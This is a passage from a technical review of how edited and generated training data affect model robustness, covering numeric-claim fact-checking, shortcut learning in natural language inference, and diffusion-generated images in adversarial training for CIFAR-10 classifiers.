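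Masking also makes it unclear whether the trained models compare numbers or only recognise signs of an edit. Every training claim containing a row of # symbols is labelled "false", so a model can reach 100% accuracy on masked claims without reading the evidence. To test this more generally, Aarnes and Setty sorted altered claims by how far the new number was from the old one. Training on all six edits raised accuracy by 7.5 points when the difference was at most 10%, but by only 2.9 points when it was over 100%. They argue that a model that only recognised edits would improve most on the conspicuous ones.

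However, the untrained model already scored 96.7% on the largest changes, so it had little room to improve. Training removed 88% of its errors on the largest changes and 62% on the smallest. The test shows that the trained model handles close numbers well, at 95.5%, but it can't rule out that some of the gain comes from recognising edits.

### Spanish claims and altered evidence

The model trained on English claims also detected wrong numbers in Spanish. On true claims that an edit had made false, it was 97.1% accurate, compared with 73.7% for the untrained model. The 73.7% figure is uncertain because the untrained model gave a readable verdict on only 175 of the 717 claims. Counting the unreadable answers as errors would lower it to 18.0%. On label-preserving edits, the two models scored nearly the same, at 79.6% and 79.0%, so the trained model still rejected about a fifth of the claims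 that remained true. Training raised accuracy by 2.0 points on the unaltered Spanish claims that both models answered.

Training on altered claims did not make the model more robust to changes in the evidence. The existing VitaminC dataset pairs a claim with two versions of a Wikipedia sentence, one supporting the claim and one contradicting it. Aarnes and Setty selected 5,227 pairs in which the versions differed in a number. The model classified both versions correctly in 84.3% of pairs without this training, but in only 54.5% with it. In one case, the trained model classified "$24.9 million" as supporting a claim that a film had "grossed more than $25 million".

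The trained model had learned to check whether two numbers were close, but not whether one was larger than the other. The edit rules may have encouraged this. When the original is "over 30 million", they label "over 25–35 million" true and "over 10–15 million" false, so the word "over" doesn't affect the label. The untrained model also had the advantage of writing out several hundred tokens of reasoning, while the trained model gave only a verdict. A prompt explaining how to check such limits raised the trained model's score to 69.2%, still well below the untrained model's.

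By contrast, a model trained on VitaminC classified both versions correctly in 96.6% of pairs but was only 79.3% accurate on unaltered QuanTemp claims. A model trained on both datasets scored 97.2% on the pairs and 96.4% on the unaltered claims, slightly above the 96.1% of the model trained only on QuanTemp and its altered claims.

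## Generated sentence pairs for natural language inference

A script could label the altered claims in the fact-checking experiments, but most edits other than changes to numbers have less predictable effects. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, the *premise* and the *hypothesis*, and labels how the second relates to the first. The label is entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if the premise makes the hypothesis false, and neutral otherwise. No simple rule gives the new label when a developer replaces a phrase in one of the sentences, so researchers have had language models write the edits and other models check them.

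### The word-overlap shortcut

The MNLI training set has about 393,000 sentence pairs from several kinds of text. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, searched it for pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. Of these pairs, 2,158 were labeled entailment and 261 were not, so a model that always predicts entailment for them is right 89% of the time. In 133 of the exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can learn these negation cases as a separate pattern and still predict entailment for all the other pairs with this word overlap.

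McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a test of 30,000 pairs made from templates, to expose the shortcut. Every hypothesis uses only words from its premise, but only half of the hypotheses follow from their premises. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". HANS combines neutral and contradiction into one label, leaving two labels, so random guessing would score 50%. BERT and three other models mostly scored below 10% on the pairs where the shortcut fails, although BERT scored 84.1% on the ordinary MNLI test.

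The shortcut persists in newer models. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) fine-tunes a LLaMA model and a Qwen model on a small part of MNLI and reports scores of 39.2% and 45.1%, respectively, on the pairs where the shortcut fails.

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new template pairs to the MNLI training set. Most of the models did very well on HANS after this training. BERT's accuracy on unaltered data rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%, but the accuracy of a model that ignores word order fell from 72.4% to 66.0%. Such a model can't distinguish "The doctor paid the actor" from "The actor paid the doctor", so correctly labeled examples that depend on the difference affect it much like label noise.

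The template pairs could also teach a new shortcut. When the researchers left out passive sentences that entail the hypothesis but kept passive sentences that don't, BERT got every example of the omitted kind wrong.

### DISCO

*DISCO* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-3 to write label-changing edits without templates. It started from SNLI, an older collection of pairs based on photo captions, and selected pairs that were ambiguous for a model. A program split each premise into phrases and replaced one phrase at a time with a blank. GPT-3 then filled the blank so that the pair would have a chosen new label. Suppose the premise is "A man is playing a guitar on stage" and the hypothesis is "A man is making music". Replacing "playing a guitar" with "sleeping" changes the label from entailment to contradiction.

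Simple rules removed edits that copied the instructions, relied on negation words or made the two sentences overlap too much. A second model, called the teacher, then compared the edited premise P′ with the original P. If H is the hypothesis and l′ the intended label, the teacher's score is

Δ = p(l′ | P′, H) − p(l′ | P, H).

If the teacher gives contradiction a probability of 0.05 before the edit and 0.90 after it, Δ is 0.85, which is good evidence that the edit worked. The final set had 75,000 examples.

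Human annotators checked a sample of 510 generated edits and agreed with the intended label in 83.1% of cases, compared with 82.6% for edits written by people. Of the edits meant to turn entailment into contradiction, 97.6% removed the entailment, but about a fifth of them produced a neutral pair instead.

The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on 100,000 SNLI pairs, with and without the DISCO examples, and evaluated each version on seven existing robustness tests. Each score is the percentage of pairs labelled correctly. The last column gives the result of training on all of SNLI, about 549,000 pairs.

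| Test | Pairs | SNLI subset | Subset + DISCO | All of SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cues in one sentence, first set | 3,261 | 82.0 | 84.1 | 82.2 |
| Cues in one sentence, second set | 371 | 71.7 | 74.1 | 69.0 |
| Shortcuts between sentences | 656 | 65.1 | 73.5 | 68.4 |
| Logical inference, first set | 9,927 | 85.5 | 92.1 | 93.6 |
| Logical inference, second set | 9,832 | 83.9 | 88.4 | 72.5 |
| Distractions and noise | 93,447 | 69.5 | 77.0 | 72.4 |
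| HANS | 30,000 | 65.8 | 70.1 | 73.1 |

Chen, Gao and colleagues report an average gain of about 6 percentage points, from 71.0% to 77.5%. These averages match the table if each test is weighted by its size, which gives the distraction test 63% of the weight. If all seven tests are weighted equally, the gain is 5.1 points.

DISCO helped less with the overlap shortcut than with most of the other weaknesses. Training on all of SNLI gave a higher HANS score than adding DISCO to the subset. Adding DISCO to WANLI, a collection that GPT-3 wrote and people labelled, lowered the HANS score from 89.4% to 87.4%. The rule against excessive overlap may be one reason. It prevents GPT-3 from using the shortcut, but it also removes pairs like the one about the doctor and the actor, which would teach a model that overlap is not enough to show entailment.

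On data from other sources, DISCO raised accuracy from 78.0% to 80.5% and from 79.1% to 80.2% on two sets of difficult MNLI pairs, and from 73.4% to 77.7% on pairs adapted from SQuAD. The researchers do not report accuracy on the ordinary SNLI test, so any loss of accuracy on unaltered SNLI pairs is unknown.

### What a similar method did to clean accuracy

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) does report worse performance on unaltered data for a similar method with newer generators. Some phrases in SNLI hypotheses almost always occur with the same label. For instance, "Nobody is" appears 1,784 times, always in a contradiction. GPT-5 mini edited the premises of pairs containing such phrases and left the hypotheses unchanged, so that the same hypothesis appeared with two different labels. Two judge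 models had to approve every edit.

Román Jaimes then fine-tuned ELECTRA-Small, a small classifier already trained on SNLI, in two ways. One used only the 29,262 selected originals and edited pairs. The other added an equal number of SNLI pairs, with a new sample drawn for each pass through the data. Consistency is the share of cases in which the model labels both the original and the edited pair correctly.

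| Further training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on originals and edits | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| Originals and edits only | 84.1% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| Equal mixture with SNLI | 88.4% | 90.3% | 81.0% |

Mixing in SNLI pairs recovered 4.3 of the 5.3 points of clean accuracy that had been lost, without reducing consistency. If inputs come from a mixture of these two test sets, the model trained on the equal mixture outperforms the original once edited inputs exceed about 10% of the total. For the model trained without SNLI pairs, the threshold is 38%.

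Román Jaimes attributes the 5.3-point loss to forgetting. The shortage of neutral examples may also have contributed. No edit had neutral as its target label, so only about one in six of the selected examples was neutral, compared with one in three in SNLI. A model trained on the selected examples alone would learn to choose neutral too rarely.

The gain in consistency is less certain than the loss in accuracy on unaltered data. The 468 edited test pairs came from the same generator and judges as the training data, so they may contain the same mistakes.

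*CoBA* (2025) describes a broader method in which the relationships in a text are changed and a language model then rewrites the text to match. It reports gains on familiar and unfamiliar data.

### Can a generator pass on its shortcuts?

A generator that has learned a shortcut may write examples that fit it more consistently than human-written ones do. All the labels can be correct, so checking them won't reveal the problem. Checking them with another model could even make it worse. Suppose the generator writes the doctor-and-actor pair and correctly labels it a contradiction. A checking model that relies on word overlap would label it entailment, so a strict filter would discard the pair, and relabelling by model agreement could give it the wrong label. The same shortcut works on the ordinary test data, so clean accuracy could rise and hide the loss of robustness from the developer.

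In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave three language models the same instructions that SNLI's crowdworkers had received, then trained classifiers on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise, a classifier should do little better than guess unless the hypotheses themselves give away the label. BERT reached 72% accuracy on the human-written hypotheses and between 86% and 96% on the generated ones. GPT-4 used "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in 133,629 pairs, and hypotheses containing "swimming" were nearly always labelled as contradictions.

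Wrong labels were not the cause, since Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's in a sample of 300 pairs. Their models wrote new hypotheses, whereas DISCO keeps the hypothesis and edits the premise. This pairs the same hypothesis with different labels, which makes hypothesis-only shortcuts less useful but doesn't remove shortcuts that depend on both sentences, such as word overlap.

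### Zhang and Pavlick's test

Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, tested whether generated data strengthen the overlap shortcut. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-2-7B on MNLI to write new pairs, and it produced about 1.8 million. They kept every pair in the right format without checking the labels.

Zhang and Pavlick used other copies of the model as classifiers. Six starting models had trained on 0, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000, 100,000 or 391,722 real MNLI pairs. Each then trained further on 18,020, 36,040 or 73,080 pairs, which were either real, generated or deliberately biased. In the biased sets, every entailment pair had complete word overlap and no other pair did. They expected the generated pairs to raise accuracy on MNLI and lower it on HANS.

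The results depended on the starting model:

- *Little earlier training.* Generated pairs improved MNLI accuracy, and with a large enough set the gain was about the same as from real pairs.
- *20,000 real pairs.* This was the only starting point with the expected pattern of rising MNLI accuracy and falling HANS accuracy.
- *391,722 real pairs.* HANS accuracy fell noticeably, but not steadily as the number of generated pairs increased. Neither real nor generated pairs improved MNLI accuracy much.

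In most settings, real pairs helped more on HANS, or did less harm, than the same number of generated pairs. The researchers conclude that generated data did not reinforce the shortcut in the way they had expected. A developer who could collect more real pairs would still usually get better robustness from them than from generated ones.

Training on the biased sets drove accuracy towards zero on the HANS pairs that break the overlap shortcut. This null result is therefore more informative, because the experiment could detect a strong enough bias. The ordinary generated pairs were far less biased. The next table uses Zhang and Pavlick's counts to estimate how many of 73,080 pairs would have complete overlap.

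| Training set | Overlapping, entailment | Overlapping, other label | Entailment share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 399 | 45 | 90% |
| Generated | 939 | 89 | 91% |
| Deliberately biased | 24,360 | 0 | 100% |

The generator more than doubled the number of overlapping pairs but hardly changed how well overlap predicted entailment. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a generator substantially strengthens a shortcut, as GPT-4 did with "swimming". The generator had also trained on the collection it was imitating, and a model working only from instructions may introduce different patterns.

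HANS scores also vary so much that a null result can't rule out a moderate loss. *UNMASK* (2026) reports BERT's accuracy as 84.6 ± 0.2% on MNLI and 9.5 ± 9.8% on the HANS pairs that break the overlap shortcut. If the ± figures are standard deviations and Llama-2 varied as much, each condition would need about 31 runs for a 5-point difference to exceed two standard errors. This variation also makes it risky to conclude much from the one starting model that behaved as predicted.

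### Were the baselines trained long enough?

A model may also improve because the added examples give it more training. Piedboeuf and Langlais (2024) argue in *On Evaluation Protocols for Data Augmentation in a Limited Data Scenario* that this explains most reported gains from older text augmentation. One earlier study had stopped training after 5 to 20 passes through the data without improvement. Piedboeuf and Langlais waited for 50 such passes and tuned the settings more carefully. Without any augmentation, this raised BERT's accuracy on SST-2, a collection of film reviews, from the 52.9% reported in earlier work to 60.6%.

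They then tested augmentation on five tasks, including sorting questions by type and detecting irony. One control repeated the original examples, and another added unused real examples to show what collecting more data would achieve. The table gives average scores over the five tasks and 15 runs, for training sets of about 10 and 20 real examples.

| Added examples | 10 real examples | 20 real examples |
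|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1 | 56.6 |
| Copies of the originals | 51.0 | 57.6 |
| Random word edits | 50.9 | 57.8 |
| Back-translation | 48.8 | 57.4 |
| GPT-3.5 paraphrases | 51.7 | 55.9 |
| New GPT-3.5 examples, from a task description | 57.3 | 59.2 |
| New GPT-3.5 examples, from three demonstrations | 60.7 | 61.5 |
| New Llama 2 examples, from three demonstrations | 54.0 | 58.1 |
| More real examples | 66.1 | 70.7 |

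The older methods did about as well as copying. Paraphrases from GPT-3.5 were no better, but new examples from the same model clearly improved the average. With 10 real examples and three demonstrations in the prompt, the new examples raised accuracy on SST-2 from 62.4% to 87.7%.

On irony detection, the same method lowered accuracy from 54.1% to 49.2% with 10 real examples and from 61.9% to 53.6% with 20. Piedboeuf and Langlais attribute the drop to distribution mismatch, since GPT-3.5 struggled with irony and with the informal style of tweets. But adding more real examples to the set of 20 also lowered accuracy, to 58.7%, so the generated text may not fully explain the drop.

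The benefit also disappeared when models were trained on a few hundred real examples for only four to eight passes through the data. The average was 75.8 without augmentation, 78.6 with copies of the real examples, and 71.6 with examples that GPT-3.5 wrote from three demonstrations. The gain from copying suggests that the baseline was again undertrained.

These experiments used only BERT, measured only clean accuracy and did not include natural language inference, so they don't show that DISCO's robustness gains came from longer training. DISCO's own results make that explanation unlikely. A model trained on the 75,000 DISCO examples alone averaged 79.9% across the seven tests, weighted equally. A model trained on the 100,000 SNLI pairs averaged 74.8%, and one trained on all of SNLI averaged 75.9%, even though all of SNLI provides several times as much training per pass as the DISCO examples.

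However, DISCO's comparison does not rule out other explanations. Its training set included the ambiguous SNLI originals along with their edited versions, and selecting those originals may have helped by itself. The teacher had also trained on MNLI and on ANLI, a collection of pairs written to fool models, and could pass on some of what it had learned from them through its choice of which edits to keep.

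A fair comparison would give every model the same real examples, number of training steps and tuning effort, and average results over the same number of runs. For DISCO, one control would add the ambiguous originals to the SNLI subset without their edits, repeating them to match the size of the augmented set. A second would replace the edits with the same number of new human-labelled pairs. Both would need testing on the ordinary SNLI test as well as the seven robustness tests.

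## Generated images in adversarial training

In the language experiments, developers wrote the altered examples before training began. In adversarial training for images, a program searches for a new damaging alteration each time the model trains on an image. Generated images give this search more starting images, whereas generated paraphrases are themselves the alterations that the developer wants to defend against.

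Most of the research uses CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs and 10,000 test photographs, each only 32 pixels wide and 32 high.

### The worst case over small pixel changes

A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 brightness values, three for each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255. The usual test lets an attacker change each value by up to 8, so a value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. Adversarial training looks for model weights θ that minimise

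average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of ℓ(f(x + δ; θ), y) ], where every entry of δ lies between −8/255 and 8/255.

Here x is an image with values rescaled to between 0 and 1, y is its label, δ is the perturbation and ℓ is the loss, which measures how wrong the prediction is. The inner maximization finds the permitted perturbation that increases the loss most for each image, and the outer minimization trains the model to withstand it.

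Such small changes are dangerous because they add up. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of the 3,072 values by 0.01 or −0.01, adds the results, and answers "cat" if the sum is above zero. Moving every value by 8/255 in the direction that lowers the sum reduces it by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96, although no single pixel looks much different.

For a neural network, the program can only approximate the worst change. It starts from a random perturbation, calculates for each value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, and moves the value a small step in that direction. It brings any value that has moved by more than 8 back to that limit. Training usually repeats this ten times per image, so each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson,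 Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

The main experiments below use a variant of adversarial training called TRADES. Its loss has one part for mistakes on the unaltered image and another for differences between the predictions on the unaltered and attacked images. A weight β on the second part lets the developer trade accuracy on unaltered images for robustness. Unless stated otherwise, robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, sometimes with another attack added.

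### Mixing real and generated images

Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, began by training an image generator and an ordinary classifier on the same 50,000 photographs. They then generated a million or more new images and had the ordinary classifier assign the pseudo-labels. Finally, they trained a robust classifier on both sets, which amounts to robust self-training with generated images in place of extra photographs. The objective is

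α · E_real[ max ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ] + (1 − α) · E_gen[ max ℓ(f(x + δ), g(x)) ],

where E_real and E_gen are averages over the real and generated images, both maxima are over permitted perturbations δ, and g is the ordinary classifier. The mixing weight α is the share of real images in each training batch. With α = 1 this is plain adversarial training, and with α = 0 the robust classifier sees only generated images.

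The weight α also determines how much each image counts. With 50,000 real images, a million generated ones and α = 0.8, each real image counts 80 times as much as a generated one.

### When generated images are good enough

Gowal and colleagues also ask when training on generated images alone would give a classifier as robust as one trained on the true distribution of images. For a model of limited capacity, two conditions are sufficient:

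1. The ordinary classifier labels every realistic image correctly.
2. The generator produces each kind of realistic image exactly as often as it occurs in reality.

If both hold, the generated data are equivalent to real data, so training on either leads to the same result. For a model of unlimited capacity, the first condition still applies, but two weaker ones can replace the second:

3. The generator never produces an unrealistic image that is within the permitted change of a realistic one but gets a different pseudo-label.
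4. The generator has some chance, however small, of producing images from every region of the realistic ones.

The third condition prevents contradictory labels. If a generated image labelled "dog" is within 8/255 of a photograph of a cat, the classifier would have to label the same image both "dog" and "cat". Random generation is unlikely to produce such an image, since even deliberate attacks without access to the classifier's weights need thousands of attempts to find one.

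A model of unlimited capacity can fit all its training images, so it doesn't matter how many of them are unrealistic. A smaller model can't fit them all, so a large share of poor images can reduce its accuracy on real ones. To test this, the researchers treated the output of one generator as if it were the real data. They trained classifiers on a mixture that was 99% blurry images and 1% "real" images from all ten categories. The largest network's robust accuracy was 17.4 points higher than the smallest's.

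None of the practical experiments fully meets these conditions. For example, the ordinary classifier was 95.7% accurate on real test images. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so not meeting them doesn't imply that generated images will do harm.

### The first CIFAR-10 results

For the crudest generator in the 2021 experiments, Gowal and colleagues used the pixels of each category's photographs to calculate the average image and the main ways the photographs varied around it. They then drew random images from a Gaussian distribution with those properties, which produced colourful blurs. When 80% of the images in each batch were real, adding the blurs raised the robust accuracy of WRN-28-10, a 36-million-parameter network, by 0.93 points. Every share of real images from 50% to 90% helped, but robust accuracy dropped when the share was below 50%.

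Ten networks trained without generated images averaged 54.44%, with a standard deviation of 0.39, so the gain is more than twice the typical variation between runs. The gain may be slightly exaggerated because it comes from the best of several mixing ratios, but results improved across a wide range of ratios, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

More realistic images helped more. The usual measure of realism is the *Fréchet inception distance*, or FID. It uses an image-recognition network to convert each image into a list of numerical features, then compares the features of the two sets of images:

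FID = ‖m_r − m_g‖² + Tr(C_r + C_g − 2(C_r C_g)^½).

Here m_r and m_g are the average features of the real and generated images, C_r and C_g describe how the features vary together, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID is better. For a single feature, FID is the squared difference in averages plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the feature averages 5 with a standard deviation of 2 in the real images, and 5.5 with a standard deviation of 1 in the generated ones, the FID is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25.

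The next table gives the best robust accuracy of WRN-28-10 when trained with a million images from each generator separately. The last column gives the largest gain in clean accuracy at any mixing ratio, so it may come from a different ratio than the best robust accuracy.

| Generator | FID | Robust accuracy | Largest clean gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.4% | – |
| Gaussian fit | 117.6 | 55.4% | not reported |
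| VDVAE | 26.4 | 55.5% | none |
| BigGAN | 13.8 | 56.0% | 1.3 points |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.6 | 58.2% | 3.5 points |
| DDPM | 3.2 | 60.7% | 2.1 points |

DDPM is a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. StyleGAN2 had a better FID than DDPM, but its images improved robust accuracy by 3.7 points, compared with 6.3 for DDPM's.

FID can fail to detect a lack of novelty, since a generator that only copied its training images would score almost perfectly. The researchers therefore mixed equal numbers of training, test and generated images and checked which set contained each generated image's nearest neighbour. For an ideal generator, each set would contain a third of these neighbours. The nearest neighbour was another generated image for 44.7% of StyleGAN2's images and 41.5% of DDPM's. DDPM is closer to the ideal, as expected, but the difference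 is small and may explain only part of its lead.

StyleGAN2 gave the larger gain in clean accuracy, though it was not the better generator for robustness. Tests on generated images can greatly overstate robustness on real ones. A classifier trained only on BigGAN images had a robust accuracy 51.6 points lower on real test photographs than on new BigGAN images. For DDPM, the gap was 5.7 points.

Generated images improved robustness even when the ordinary classifier that assigned their pseudo-labels was only 74.5% accurate. With those labels, WRN-28-10 reached a robust accuracy of 58.2%, 3.7 points more than without generated images. If the classifier was about as accurate on generated images as on real ones, about a quarter of the pseudo-labels were wrong. More accurate classifiers gave better results.

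With 100 million DDPM images and longer training, the 267-million-parameter WRN-70-16 reached 66.1%, a record in 2021 that later models have far surpassed.

### Two separate costs

The WRN-70-16 trained with a million generated images had a clean accuracy of 86.9%, almost 9 points below the ordinary classifier's 95.7%. Adversarial training caused this loss, and the generated images recovered a little of it, since the same robust network scored 85.3% without them. With 100 million generated images, clean accuracy rose to 88.7%.

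Comparing adversarially trained models with and without generated images shows the effect of the images themselves. Each cell in the next table gives the percentage without DDPM images, then with them.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.3 → 86.9 | 57.1 → 63.6 |
| CIFAR-10, limit on the total change | 90.9 → 90.8 | 74.5 → 78.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.9 → 60.5 | 30.0 → 33.5 |
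| SVHN (house numbers) | 92.9 → 94.2 | 56.8 → 60.9 |
| TinyImageNet (200 categories) | 51.6 → 61.0 | 21.6 → 26.7 |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 68.7 → 68.8 | 44.4 → 45.3 |

Clean accuracy fell in only two rows. The larger fall was 0.4 points on CIFAR-100, where robust accuracy rose 3.5 points, so the augmented model is more accurate overall once attackers alter more than about 10% of its inputs. Wrong pseudo-labels may have caused this fall, since the ordinary classifier was only 80% accurate on CIFAR-100, which suggests that about a fifth of the labels were wrong. The comparison model also came from an earlier study, and differences in training could explain a gap this small.

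The ImageNet row is for ResNet-152, a large network. The smaller ResNet-50 gained only 0.2 points of robust accuracy, which fits the theory that a model needs enough capacity to benefit from imperfect images.

### Better diffusion models

Two years later, *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) replaced DDPM with a newer diffusion model, EDM, and kept the training procedure almost the same as in earlier work. EDM can generate an image of a requested category, so the category serves as the label and no classifier is needed to assign one. With 50 million of these images, WRN-70-16 reached 70.7% robust and 93.3% clean accuracy, each more than 4.5 points above the 2021 record. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy reached 75.2%, so generated images do not inevitably cause the slight loss seen in the earlier experiment.

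A more controlled experiment varied the number of EDM images used to train a WRN-28-10 network while keeping the number of training steps the same. This rules out longer training as an explanation for any differences in the results. Longer training is one of the explanations that Piedboeuf and Langlais proposed for gains from text augmentation.

| Generated images | Best clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, end of training |
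|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 100,000 | 88.2% | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 500,000 | 90.8% | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 1 million | 91.1% | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| 50 million | 91.2% | 64.5% | 64.5% |

Without generated images, robust accuracy peaked early and then fell by 9 points, because the network kept fitting attacked versions of the same 50,000 photographs and became worse at classifying new ones. With 500,000 generated images, this overfitting disappeared. Clean accuracy rose by 6.2 points, which supports the view of Raghunathan and colleagues that much of the drop in clean accuracy from adversarial training comes from a shortage of data.

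Going beyond a million images helped this small network little unless it also trained for longer. With 20 million images, extending training from 400 to 2,400 passes raised robust accuracy from 63.7% to 67.3% and clean accuracy from 91.3% to 92.6%.

Wang and colleagues varied the quality of the images by changing the number of steps EDM took to remove noise. The rest of the training stayed the same, except that the images in the last row were generated without a requested category and needed pseudo-labels.

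| Images | FID | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested category, 5 steps | 35.54 | 88.9% | 57.8% |
| Requested category, 10 steps | 2.48 | 91.0% | 62.8% |
| Requested category, 20 steps | 1.82 | 91.1% | 63.4% |
| No requested category, 20 steps | 1.96 | 89.8% | 62.5% |

Even the worst generated images were better than none. Most of the benefit of higher quality came from reducing FID from 35.5 to 2.5, and the next reduction added only about half a point of robust accuracy. That gain is probably real, since five repeated runs varied by only about 0.1 points. Images generated without a requested category did worse than the 10-step images despite their better FID. Label errors may be the reason, since FID doesn't measure whether labels are correct.

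Developers can still trade between clean and robust accuracy by changing the TRADES weight β. Raising β from 2 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 62.3% to 63.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 92.5% to 91.1%. With these accuracies, the higher setting is more accurate overall only if attackers alter more than about 57% of the inputs. Raising β further, to 8, slightly lowered both accuracies.

### A scaling law that includes image quality

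Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know how far larger networks, more images and better generators could raise robust accuracy. They generated seven training sets with FIDs from 35.54 down to 1.65 and trained eight networks, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million images. They then fitted a formula for the loss on test images, which combines errors on unaltered and attacked images. With the fitted numbers filled in, it is

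L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + B′ / D^0.23 + E′,

where B′ = 9.89 × (1 + FID)^−0.28 and E′ = 0.48 × (1 + FID)^0.16.

The first term is the loss from having too small a network. N is the number of parameters, and doubling it reduces this term by about 15%.

The second term, in which D is the number of training images, is the loss from having too few of them. Its numerator B′ is smaller for poor generators, so producing more of their images lowers the loss less. Going from 10 million to 100 million images lowers the predicted loss by 0.076 at an FID of 1.65, but by only 0.047 at an FID of 14.26.

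E′ is the loss that would remain with a network of unlimited size and unlimited images from the same generator. It rises with FID, so a worse generator raises the lowest loss that scaling can reach.

The researchers convert loss to robust accuracy with a straight line, accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 L. Applying this line to E′ gives the highest accuracy that each generator could support:

| FID | Remaining loss E′ | Highest robust accuracy |
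|---|---|---|
| 14.26 | 0.74 | 70% |
| 6.79 | 0.67 | 76% |
| 2.48 | 0.59 | 82% |
| 1.65 | 0.56 | 84% |
| 0 | 0.48 | 90% |

Their best network had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, counting repeats. At an FID of 1.65, the formula's three terms are 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561, which give a predicted robust accuracy of 73.6%. The network reached 73.7% under AutoAttack, with a clean accuracy of 93.7%. The formula predicts accuracy under a weaker attack, which usually gives scores about a point higher than AutoAttack, so the network did slightly better than predicted. The training set also included one real photograph for every seven generated images, which may have helped. Another network, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7% robust and 93.3% clean accuracy, also above the previous record.

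About four-fifths of the best network's predicted loss comes from E′. A perfect generator would raise the predicted robust accuracy to 78% with the same network and number of images.

The formula accurately predicted losses for two training sets that the researchers left out when fitting it, but it fitted poorly when they included the set with an FID of 35.54. The 90% limit is much less certain than the predictions for existing networks because it is far above any accuracy the researchers observed. A second formula they fitted to the experiments has a remaining loss of 0.52 for perfect images, which the same conversion turns into a limit of 87%.

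By one estimate, reaching human performance through scaling alone would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations. Running them on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024 would take roughly 3,000 years.

### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

Part of the predicted limit may come from the test. AutoAttack fooled the best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then tried to classify those attacked images. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the recorded label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. Some no longer showed a clear object. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had produced what looked like an object of another category, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

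The three people were right on about 64% of the 2,629 images. If they had classified all the others correctly, their accuracy on the full attacked test set would have been 90.5%, close to the limit from the first formula. The agreement could be a coincidence, because this figure depends on three colleagues and on attacks aimed at one network. Excluding the invalid images would raise the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

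The invalid images are examples of the problem Tramèr and colleagues described, in which a change within the size limit alters the correct label. This problem can also arise during training. Bartoldson and colleagues show a photograph of a horse that looks partly like a dog after the ten-step training attack but is still labelled "horse", so the attack has introduced label noise into a correctly labelled example. They don't report how often this happens, so its contribution to the loss of clean accuracy is unknown.

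### The current record

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests robust image classifiers with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists MeanSparse WRN-94-16 as the RobustBench leader on CIFAR-10, with 75.3% robust and 93.6% clean accuracy. The paper doesn't describe the model's training data. But the model has the same architecture as Bartoldson and colleagues' best network and almost the same clean accuracy, so it probably builds on that network, which was trained on generated images.

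Generated images have reduced the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training but have not eliminated it. The leader's clean accuracy is 5.9 points below the 99.5% of the best ordinary classifier. If the ordinary classifier failed on every attacked image, the robust one would be more accurate overall once attackers altered about 7% of the inputs. Across all 98 robust CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel examined, the average gap was 12.0 points, or 7.6 against an ordinary classifier of the same or a similar architecture. On CIFAR-100, the gap for similar architectures was 17.5 points.

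*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) adds a diffusion model's internal representations of images as a second training signal. For a WRN-28-10 already trained with generated images, this raised clean accuracy from 92.4% to 93.2% and robust accuracy from 67.3% to 67.9%.

### Would retrieved photographs work better?

An image generator is trained on real images, so a developer could train on those instead of generated ones. Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) compared the two options in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*. They used Stable Diffusion, which was trained on LAION-2B, a collection of two billion captioned images. For each of five classification tasks, they generated images of the relevant categories and searched LAION-2B for real ones. They filtered both sets the same way and used each to fine-tune CLIP, a model already trained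 on images and captions.

Retrieved real images did as well as generated ones or better on every task. The difference was largest in identifying types of aircraft, where 139,000 generated images raised accuracy from 64.9% to 68.7% and the same number of retrieved images raised it to 82.7%. It took 500,000 generated images to match the accuracy from 15,000 retrieved ones. Adding generated images to the full retrieved set lowered accuracy.

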